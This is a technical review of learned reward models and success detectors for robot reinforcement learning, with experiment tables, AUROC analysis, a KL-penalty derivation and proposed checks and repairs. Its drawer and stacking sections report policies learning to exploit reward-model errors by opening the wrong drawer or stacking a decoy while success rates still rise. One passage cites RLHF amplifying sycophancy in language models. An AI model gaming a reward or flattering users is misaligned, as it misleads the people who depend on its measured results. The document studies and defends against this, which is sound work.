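Huang and colleagues use examples of correct behavior to set the threshold so that the model recognizes a chosen share of them, such as 90%. This limits missed successes on similar examples but gives no guarantee about false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures.

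The table shows results for Pixl2R, one of the two reward models tested. The scores combine success rates across subtasks and are not comparable between games.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
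| Pixl2R with BIMI, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without BIMI, the learned reward was worse than no added reward in all three games. BIMI tripled the score in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds, and helped a little in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, a survival game, it made a poor result worse. BIMI plus the exploration bonus was clearly better than the bonus alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

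False positives may not be the main problem in Crafter. On test recordings from that game, 98% of the Pixl2R model's positive judgments were correct. Huang and colleagues blame the poor policies on unfamiliar behavior during training, which often produced false positives. But they also found that their fixed list of instructions limited the agent because it didn't cover events such as a zombie attack. Even perfect rewards for those instructions might therefore have produced a poor policy.

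### Robometer and RoboReward on a real arm

The closest evidence from a physical robot is a 2026 experiment by Liang and colleagues, who compared their own Robometer with RoboReward. They trained an arm with scores from one or the other, using DSRL to steer a pretrained policy called $\pi_0$. In the single-stage task, the arm had to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. The two-stage task was the one with the corn and the lid.

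| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in the pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Each result comes from 20 trials. For the bowl, the two trained policies succeeded 11 and 17 times, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference on the two-stage task, which was 4 successes compared with 14. Neither calculation accounts for how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

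During training on the bowl task, RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, so only 12% of its success signals were correct. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false ones. Calculating the models' error rates would also require the numbers of missed successes and correctly rejected failures. Robometer's 18 correct signals also don't prove that its false positives are extremely rare. Even if 15% of its success signals were false on average, it would get 18 right in a row about 5% of the time.

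Each model scored attempts by the policy it was training, so the counts partly depend on how training changed that policy. If RoboReward rewards the arm for picking up the wrong object, the arm does so more often and produces more false positives. More attempts also fit within the 10,000 training steps when some end early.

RoboReward's policy still improved from 20% to 55%, so training can help even when most success signals are false. This may be because the false rewards were spread over several wrong behaviors, while the true ones all reinforced the same task.

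The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives, because RoboReward also identified fewer true successes and gave coarser scores. It was also designed to grade complete attempts, but Liang and colleagues used it to supply rewards and detect success while attempts were still in progress.

### How a false detection changes the attempt

Checking for success throughout an attempt makes a false positive more likely, and a single one is enough to end the attempt. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false positive at each check and its errors are independent, 30 checks will wrongly end 26% of failed attempts. A missed success can still be caught at a later check. Under the same assumption, a detector that misses an open drawer half the time will miss it five times in a row only 3% of the time. Errors on neighboring frames are usually related, so the real differences will be smaller.

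In the bowl task, RoboReward's top grade ended the attempt, so an arm that received it after picking up the wrong object had no chance to put the object down and find the bowl. Ending the attempt also stopped the penalty per step, which increased the incentive to make the mistake. Missed successes also did harm, because the attempt continued for up to 240 steps and the arm could disturb the bowl it had already placed.

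False detections did more damage in the two-stage task. The starting policy often dropped the corn near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward frequently scored these failures 5 out of 5. The system then switched to the lid instruction, so the arm stopped trying to put the corn in the pot and practiced placing the lid on a pot with no corn in it. The penalty per step also fell, which rewarded the arm for missing the pot.

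In tests after training, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Robometer rarely accepted a drop outside the pot, so the arm had to complete the first stage before it could move on.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Requiring more confidence before accepting a success can reduce false positives. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to select practice attempts for a robot policy. A video model simulated the attempts, and a VLM judged which had succeeded. The policy then learned to imitate the accepted attempts and successful real ones.

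When prompted directly for a yes or no, the VLM answered "yes" too often. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labeled by hand.

| | Direct yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Successes missed | 7 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
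| Failures rejected | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| True successes among accepted attempts | 65% | 83% |

The stricter rule removed six false positives but missed five more successes. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 65%. On this sample, the change is worthwhile unless a missed success does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false positive. The new false positive rate is also uncertain because the sample has only 18 failures. The observed rate is 11%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 35%.

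The 0.8 threshold helps more when successes are rarer. In one task, drawing a circle, the starting policy succeeded 22% of the time. If 500 simulated attempts had the same success rate and the VLM's error rates stayed the same, the direct answers would accept about 75 successes and 173 failures. The 0.8 threshold would accept about 50 successes and 43 failures, which is a third fewer successes than the direct answers, and almost half of the accepted attempts would still be failures.

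Missed successes do relatively little harm in imitation learning, because the policy doesn't learn from rejected attempts. In online training with a penalty for each step, an unrecognized success can instead make the policy less likely to repeat the actions that produced it. Even in imitation learning, a strict filter may remove the successes that are hardest to recognize, such as those partly hidden by the arm, and leave the policy with few examples of them.

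After two rounds of this training, average success across five kinds of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the successful real attempts gave 75.2%, so the simulated attempts appear to have helped. But Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy on the attempts accepted by the direct answers, so it is unclear how much the stricter threshold contributed. Halving the number of simulated attempts made the robot worse at drawing circles, which suggests that discarding too many good attempts could also hurt.

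A stricter threshold helps only if the model is less confident about false successes than about real ones. RoboReward's threshold could not be made stricter, because an attempt already needed the highest grade to count as a success. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's average confidence was almost as high for the wrong drawer as for the correct one, so a threshold high enough to reject most wrong drawers would probably reject many correct ones too.

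## Can a robot succeed more often while also learning the wrong behavior?

Yes. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward. After training, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer by mistake more often, and the two increases were about the same size. Before training, Robometer had separated successes from failures well. An engineer who relied on that result and the rising success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

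### The drawer and stacking tasks

Both tasks contain an object that the robot can easily mistake for the right one. In the drawer task, success again means opening the middle drawer at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an unsuccessful attempt that opens it more than 20 mm further is a wrong-object failure. The remaining attempts are "other failures", and in most of them the robot makes little progress.

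In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lies nearby, and stacking it counts as the wrong-object failure. In both tasks, the simulator determines the outcome from positions and contacts, which the reward model never receives.

The robot starts with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. In the main experiments, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts all 252 million parameters of the network that turns noise into actions. One training run has 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts.

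The reward model, Robometer, stays frozen during training. After each attempt, it receives eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame is the only reward. Every drawer attempt lasts 300 steps and earns one reward at the end, so the robot can't gain anything by hovering or by ending the attempt early. If training goes wrong, Robometer's score is therefore more likely to be the cause.

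The control runs use the same starting policy and algorithm, but their reward comes from the simulator. It is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. If wrong-object failures increased as much under this reward, the task or the algorithm would be the likely cause.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, including successful ones.

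| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

After training on Robometer, the arm succeeded in about 27% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 25%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the control. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, while the change in the five control runs ranged from −0.4 to 4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern.

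The success rate also misses some of the wrong behavior, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over all eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points, but only 4.8 of those points came from attempts that left the upper drawer alone. In the control runs, such attempts accounted for 10.8 of the 14.5 points gained.

RoboReward 8B produced the same combination, so the problem isn't limited to one model. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer partly on videos paired with the wrong instructions so that it would not reward the wrong task, but it evidently didn't learn to tell one drawer from another.

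The third row uses the reward scheme that Liang and colleagues used on their real arm, which gives a penalty at each step until Robometer detects a success. In a separate set of drawer attempts, Robometer classified 89% of the wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of the actual successes. It also did so earlier for the failures, at step 236 on average compared with step 295, so the penalties ended sooner when the robot opened the wrong drawer.

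Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from a second policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Robometer again raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8). Because they tested every policy from the same starting conditions, they could compare each attempt before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Movement between successes and wrong-object failures nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures becoming successes. Both groups grew from attempts in which the robot had previously achieved little.

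### The same policies on a physical arm

Simulated camera images might have caused errors in Robometer that don't matter for real robots. Luo and colleagues therefore built the drawer scene at full scale and ran the policies without further training on a Franka Research 3 arm. Success required opening the middle drawer by at least 6 cm.

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
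|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on the completion measure | 24 | 12 |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Their wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than the control's, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Luo and colleagues had chosen this comparison before the first trial, and all three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any control run. The rise in success from 13 to 21 is less certain because its interval includes zero.

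These trials show that the wrong behavior carries over to a real arm, but they didn't include training a policy on the arm with a reward model that takes real camera images as input.

### Why the accuracy check passed

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a model separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

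On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. For wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was only 0.539, which is close to guessing, while for all other failures it was 0.914.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the two. With $n_W$ wrong-object failures and $n_O$ other failures, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n_W\,A_W + n_O\,A_O}{n_W + n_O},$$

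where $A_W$ compares successes with wrong-object failures only and $A_O$ compares them with other failures only. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so the formula gives $(72 \times 0.539 + 352 \times 0.914)/424 = 0.850$.

With these proportions, the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76 even if Robometer had made the worst possible mistake and scored every wrong-object failure above every success, which would make $A_W$ 0. Something similar happened in the experiment with the second starting policy. Across all the attempts collected there, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 for that comparison.

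The same problem occurs in other fields. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that broad diagnostic labels had hidden. In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove a more general version of the formula, with loan applicants and fraud cases in mind. In their small example, the overall AUC is 0.889 even though the model does no better than guessing within one of the two groups.

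Computing a robot reward's AUROC separately for each kind of failure would reveal the weak ranking, but not how it affects training. The supervised starting policy's successes scored slightly higher on average than its wrong-object failures (0.64 compared with 0.61), so one might expect training to favor the successes.

### How training redistributes attempts

To see why both outcomes grew, it helps to return to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the example of the tilted cabinet, because the best policy under it has an exact formula. With the starting policy as the reference, the divergence is

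$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces rollout $\tau$ and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability under the new policy.

Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ means weaker optimization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the solution for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole sequences of states. The first step is to write the reward $r(\tau)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$ and combine it with the penalty:

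$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) - \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} = -\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}.$$

The product $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$ in the denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all rollouts. Dividing it by its total $Z$ turns it into a proper policy,

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

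and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. It takes the starting policy's rollouts and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

For simplicity, this example assumes that all rollouts with the same outcome get the same reward and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The starting shares and mean rewards below come from the drawer experiment, and the mean for other failures is derived from the overall average of 0.32.

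| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | Factor $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 2.08, gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by well over half because both score far higher than most of the robot's attempts. The small difference in score between successes and wrong-object failures hardly matters at this stage.

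More generally, as $1/\beta$ increases from zero, the logarithm of an outcome's share changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid \text{outcome}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean over all rollouts. Wrong-object failures have a mean reward of $0.61$, which is $0.29$ above the overall mean of $0.32$, so they become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition earlier, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Agreement becomes more common under weak optimization if it earns more reward on average than correction does.

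The condition depends on the starting policy as well as on the reward. Suppose the robot already opened the correct drawer in 90% of attempts, with 5% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures. If each outcome kept the same mean score, the overall mean would be about 0.616. Wrong-object failures would score slightly below that mean, so they would become slightly rarer. A reward model could therefore be harmful for improving a poor policy even if it is harmless for fine-tuning a good one.

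### What happens under stronger optimization

The overall mean rises as a policy improves, so an outcome whose share grows at first may shrink later. In the simplified example, lowering $\beta$ raises the share of wrong-object failures to a peak of about 37% near $\beta = 0.11$. Below that value, the difference between 0.64 and 0.61 starts to have a noticeable effect, and successes displace the other outcomes.

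Real scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, and this can change which outcome training ends up favoring. Shapira and colleagues note that under strong optimization, a few rollouts with extremely high rewards can dominate, even if similar rollouts score poorly on average. In the experiment with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

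Luo and colleagues produced this stronger effect in a smaller setup, where the diffusion policy stays fixed and training only chooses among 24 noise sequences. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed a problem in this run. The problem is harder to notice in the milder training of the full policy because successes are still rising.

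The small set-up also let Luo and colleagues test the size of the changes that the formula predicts. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. They chose each $\beta$ to match the reward gain that training had reached, so these predictions weren't forecasts.

The formula is less accurate for full training. PPO limited the size of each update instead of subtracting the penalty, and it could create behavior that the starting policy had never shown. Using the individual scores of the 512 starting attempts, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a different reward, based on a success classifier, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but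 the policy gained only 16.

### Competition between outcomes in the stacking task

The drawer calculation assumes that a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt, which wasn't true in stacking. Half of the stacking policy's demonstrations used the target cube and half used the decoy, and the policy had learned to choose mostly by position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, it largely kept picking from the same place, so it stacked the other cube.

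Training such a policy to prefer one position makes stacks with one cube more common and stacks with the other less common. The relevant comparison is then between wrong-object stacks and correct stacks, excluding the many attempts that produce no stack.

Robometer scored stacks higher when the robot used the cube in the second position, whichever of the two reddish cubes that was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was there. Before training, the robot stacked the decoy in about a fifth of attempts in either arrangement. Training on Robometer raised this to 69% with the decoy in the second position. With the target there, it fell to zero and success reached 88%.

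A third arrangement put the target back in the first position and included attempts with the near-red decoy as well as attempts with the blue one. Robometer scored blue stacks very low. Because the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, those low scores should have steered it away from the second position whichever decoy was there. A policy that treated each decoy separately would have made more near-red mistakes. Wrong-object stacks disappeared with both decoys, which fits a shared choice better.

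### A check before training

All these predictions use only the starting policy's attempts, which makes it possible to test a reward before spending robot time on training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once from each of the chosen test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward that training would use.
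4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It covered nine combinations of starting policy, scene and reward. The table includes the repaired "re-rendered" reward, explained below.

| Task and starting point | Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for comparison | Predicted growth | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
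|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer with a cost per step | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favored position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
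| Stacking, target in favored position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colors | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favored position | Re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when growth is measured relative to a control trained on the simulator's own reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. They made the other two, for the drawer experiments with the plain Robometer reward, after running those experiments.

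This is a good record, but the nine cases come from two tasks and only three starting policies. The check also requires judging which attempts compete. In all three stacking arrangements, wrong-object stacks scored above the mean of all attempts under Robometer, so the comparison that works for drawers would have predicted that these stacks would become more common each time. That prediction would have been wrong in two of the three arrangements. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison in advance because they had studied how the policy picks a cube. An engineer with a new policy would need to study its behavior in a similar way.

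Someone also has to think of a type of failure before labeling it. Once a person has defined the wrong-drawer error, a simulator can flag it automatically, and on a real robot a person can look for it in a few hundred videos. But if the robot sometimes tilts the cabinet and nobody has made that a category, those attempts are grouped with the other failures, and averaging hides their high scores. Watching the highest-scoring failures of any kind would be a quick precaution.

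Any set of recordings may miss rare failures, and the check does not cover behavior that first appears during the policy's training.

The check seems to work on real images. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 over all attempts. The check would have predicted the problem from those videos. Only 10 of them showed wrong-object failures, but the gap was far too large to be explained by the small sample.

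### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, it has to change, because training more gently doesn't solve the problem. Starting from the second drawer policy, training on Robometer had increased wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and by 3.8 points after 40. Stopping early would have limited both the mistake and the improvement.

One option is a classifier trained on labeled outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 drawer attempts. Starting from the second policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost identical results, so Robometer added nothing measurable to the classifier. However, the classifier works for only one task, and it requires the kind of labeling effort that a general reward model should save.

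The other repair needs no labels. After a simulated attempt, the software restores the scene at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the same instruction. Suppose the instruction names the middle drawer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead, the new images show that drawer unmoved, and the robot appears to pull at nothing. If it opened the middle drawer, the relevant part of the scene looks the same as in the original images.

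On the drawer task, re-rendering lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, nearly the same changes as those from training on the simulator's completion measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

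On the Franka arm, the drawer policies from these runs succeeded about as often as those trained on plain Robometer but had fewer wrong-object failures (10.8% of trials versus 24.2%). Luo and colleagues ran these trials after the others instead of alternating them, so small changes in the set-up could have affected the comparison.

Rendering the images a second time without moving the objects back didn't help. The three stacking runs with that reward ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. The repair must therefore work because it resets the objects, not because of the rendering itself.

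The other experiment used a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The rule had withheld the reward from nearly all the successful attempts, since 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Re-rendering avoids this because it ignores such movements instead of penalizing them.

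For the same reason, the repaired reward gives the robot no incentive to leave other objects alone. A robot that opens both drawers gets the same images, and so the same score, as one that makes the same motions but opens only the middle drawer. This may be acceptable for drawers, but not if the other object is a full glass.

The repair also needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore and redraw each moment of an attempt. A camera on a real robot can't replace the simulator because it records only what happened. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training in simulation and then moving the finished policy to the arm, which works only for tasks that the simulator reproduces well enough.

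## Which changes make a reward model notice failure?

Training the reward model on failed attempts has the best support so far. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) fine-tuned Robometer on small sets of failures, then used the fine-tuned model to train a real robot arm. Average success on three tasks was between 60% and 73%, depending on where the failures came from, compared with 40% using the original Robometer.

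Failures are hard to collect, so researchers have also tried creating artificial ones or training reward models without any. These approaches differ mainly in which failures they can represent.

| Change | Failures it can represent | Main cost | Policy trained on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind successful videos | Progress that the robot undoes | Almost none | Yes |
| Clip successful videos | Stopping too early | Automatic labeling and checking | Yes |
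| Pair videos with wrong instructions | Doing a different task | Automatic labeling and checking | Yes |
| Compare pairs of attempts | Any recorded failure | Recordings of failures | Yes |
| Mark stalls and setbacks | Losses partway through an attempt | People's time | Yes |
| Stage failures in a simulator | Scripted slips, drops and collisions | Building scenes and scripts | Yes |
| Put failure videos in the prompt | Failures like the examples | A few labeled failures per task | No |
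| Predict the next successful change | Any visible departure from the prediction | Many successful videos | Yes |
| Reduce the weight of doubtful scores | Cases where two estimates disagree | Extra scoring and a goal image | Yes, within a larger system |

### Failures made from successful videos

The easiest way to create an artificial failure is to play part of a successful video in reverse. ReWiND and Robometer both train on such videos. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues play a stretch of a demonstration forward and then part of it backward, and each frame keeps its original progress label. If a 100-frame video plays up to frame 80 and then back to frame 30, the label rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.3, so a model that only counts frames can't fit the labels.

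Rewinding shows only setbacks in which the robot retraces its own path, so it leaves out slips and drops.

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos at early, middle and late points, which gave them examples of unfinished tasks. A clip that ends as the gripper reaches the drawer handle can teach the model that reaching the handle isn't enough. But the clip ends before anything has gone wrong, so it can't show what a failed attempt looks like.

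The other edit keeps the whole video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video, and language models propose commands that the robot carried out only partly or not at all. A final check rejects examples whose grade doesn't fit the rubric. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, a command to put it on a shelf might earn partial credit, and a command to clean the pot would earn none. These steps are too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues ran them once and trained RoboReward on the results.

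Removing only the clipped videos raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.075 grades, a smaller increase than removing both edits caused. Removing them again made almost no difference on real policy attempts. Lee and colleagues trained their policies using a model that had learned from both edits, so the policy results don't show how much either edit helped.

### Learning which attempt is better

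Recordings of real failures show mistakes that edited videos can't, but they are hard to label with a progress value. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking Robometer which of two attempts is better. Its training minimizes the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}.$$

The progress loss uses elapsed-time labels from demonstrations. Robometer assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and its progress score is the average of those levels, weighted by probability. The success loss trains a separate output to be 1 at the last frame of a demonstration and 0 before that. The preference loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the better video. The loss is 0.22 if $P$ is 0.8 and 1.61 if $P$ is 0.2.

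Liang and colleagues make the pairs in three ways:

- They take two attempts at the same task that differ in outcome or in known progress, such as a success and a failure.
- They take videos of two different tasks and give the instruction for one of them. The other video gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- They take a stretch of a demonstration and a rewound version of it.

Each video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't choose between them by length. The training set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The comparisons need no new human labels, although someone must know which recordings are failures.

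Most failed recordings have no progress labels, so they influence the progress score only through the network that the progress and preference outputs share. That influence still improved how well the final scores ranked attempts.

Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer as a failure detector on seven tasks. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Its scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

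### Marking the moment of a setback

A comparison between whole attempts doesn't show when something went wrong. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on the shelf. The attempt succeeds, so the model learns to prefer the video even though it includes a drop. Nie and colleagues trained Event2Reward on labels for events like this drop. Each label specifies how the scores of certain frames should compare with that of a reference frame, usually one just before the event.

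| Event | Required relation between scores |
|---|---|
| Stall | About the same as at the reference frame |
| Setback with recovery | Lower than both before the setback and after the recovery |
| No further progress | No higher than at the reference frame |
| Setback without recovery | Lower than before the setback |

For a setback with recovery, the loss at a frame $t$ during the setback is

$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{after}}) + m\big)^2,$$

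where $p$ is the progress score and $m$ is a margin. If the score is 0.6 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.1, a score of 0.7 during the drop gives a loss of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Any score of 0.5 or lower gives no loss. Nobody has to decide exactly how much progress the robot lost.

These relations need to be combined with elapsed-time labels. When Nie and colleagues continued training on the relations alone, the scores within a video varied by only 0.002 on average, compared with 0.51 when they used both kinds of label. Scores that vary so little can still be in the right order, but they give a robot almost no shaping reward.

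A controlled experiment on four LIBERO tasks compared the policies that resulted from different labels. Every reward model started from the same checkpoint.

| Labels in continued training | Policy success, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and preferences | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and event relations | 36.7% |
| Same mix of videos as the event version, relation loss switched off | 19.1% |

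The last row rules out the extra videos as the explanation. The policy's shaping reward came from changes between neighboring scores, which the event relations constrain directly. Preferences may have added nothing here because they compare whole attempts and don't directly constrain those changes.

Even the event-trained model missed many setbacks. On held-out failures with an unrecovered setback, its scores satisfied the required relation 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the model trained only on elapsed-time labels. The policies improved greatly even though setback detection improved only modestly.

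For the full dataset, Nie and colleagues inspected almost 100,000 real-robot recordings and kept 72,592. A person annotated each of these without seeing the labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On a subset of 8,146 recordings, the human annotation and GPT-5.6 Sol's label matched on the main type of event 88% of the time.

That large dataset may matter less than a few examples from the task at hand. On ten LIBERO tasks, skipping the training stage that used it lowered final success from 72.2% to 70.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Both versions had adapted to the tasks with about 20 recordings each.

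For the real-robot experiments, Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward and Robometer to each task with the same five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the events in the flawed attempts took about a minute per task. On the three insertion tasks, Event2Reward's policies reached 60.0% success after 30 minutes, compared with 37.8% for Robometer's. On three other manipulation tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%.

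### Staging failures in a simulator

A simulator can produce and automatically label the slips and drops missing from edited videos. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divided pick-and-place tasks into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbed the robot at a chosen stage.

| Behavior | How they caused it | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Planned a path with collision avoidance off | Rises until the collision, then falls |
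| Missed grasp | Shifted the point where the gripper closes | Rises until the attempted grasp, then falls |
| Drop | Rotated the gripper randomly while it carried the object | Rises until the drop, then falls |
| Jittery success | Added small random motions to the joints | Lower than for a smooth success |
| Recovery | Planned a new path after a collision | Falls, then rises again |

A disturbance doesn't always have the intended effect (a shifted gripper may still catch the object), so automatic checks discard episodes that don't match their label.

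Fang and colleagues combined about 12,500 of these simulated episodes, including undisturbed successes, with recordings from other sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's average prediction error was 0.131 when trained without failures and 0.081 when trained with them. This shows that the model learned to reproduce the failure labels, but it is weaker evidence that the labels match human judgment, because the same rules produced the labels for the simulated training and test episodes. Leaving out the failures also made the training set smaller, which may explain part of the difference. On real recordings from the public DROID dataset, the full model's error was 0.259.

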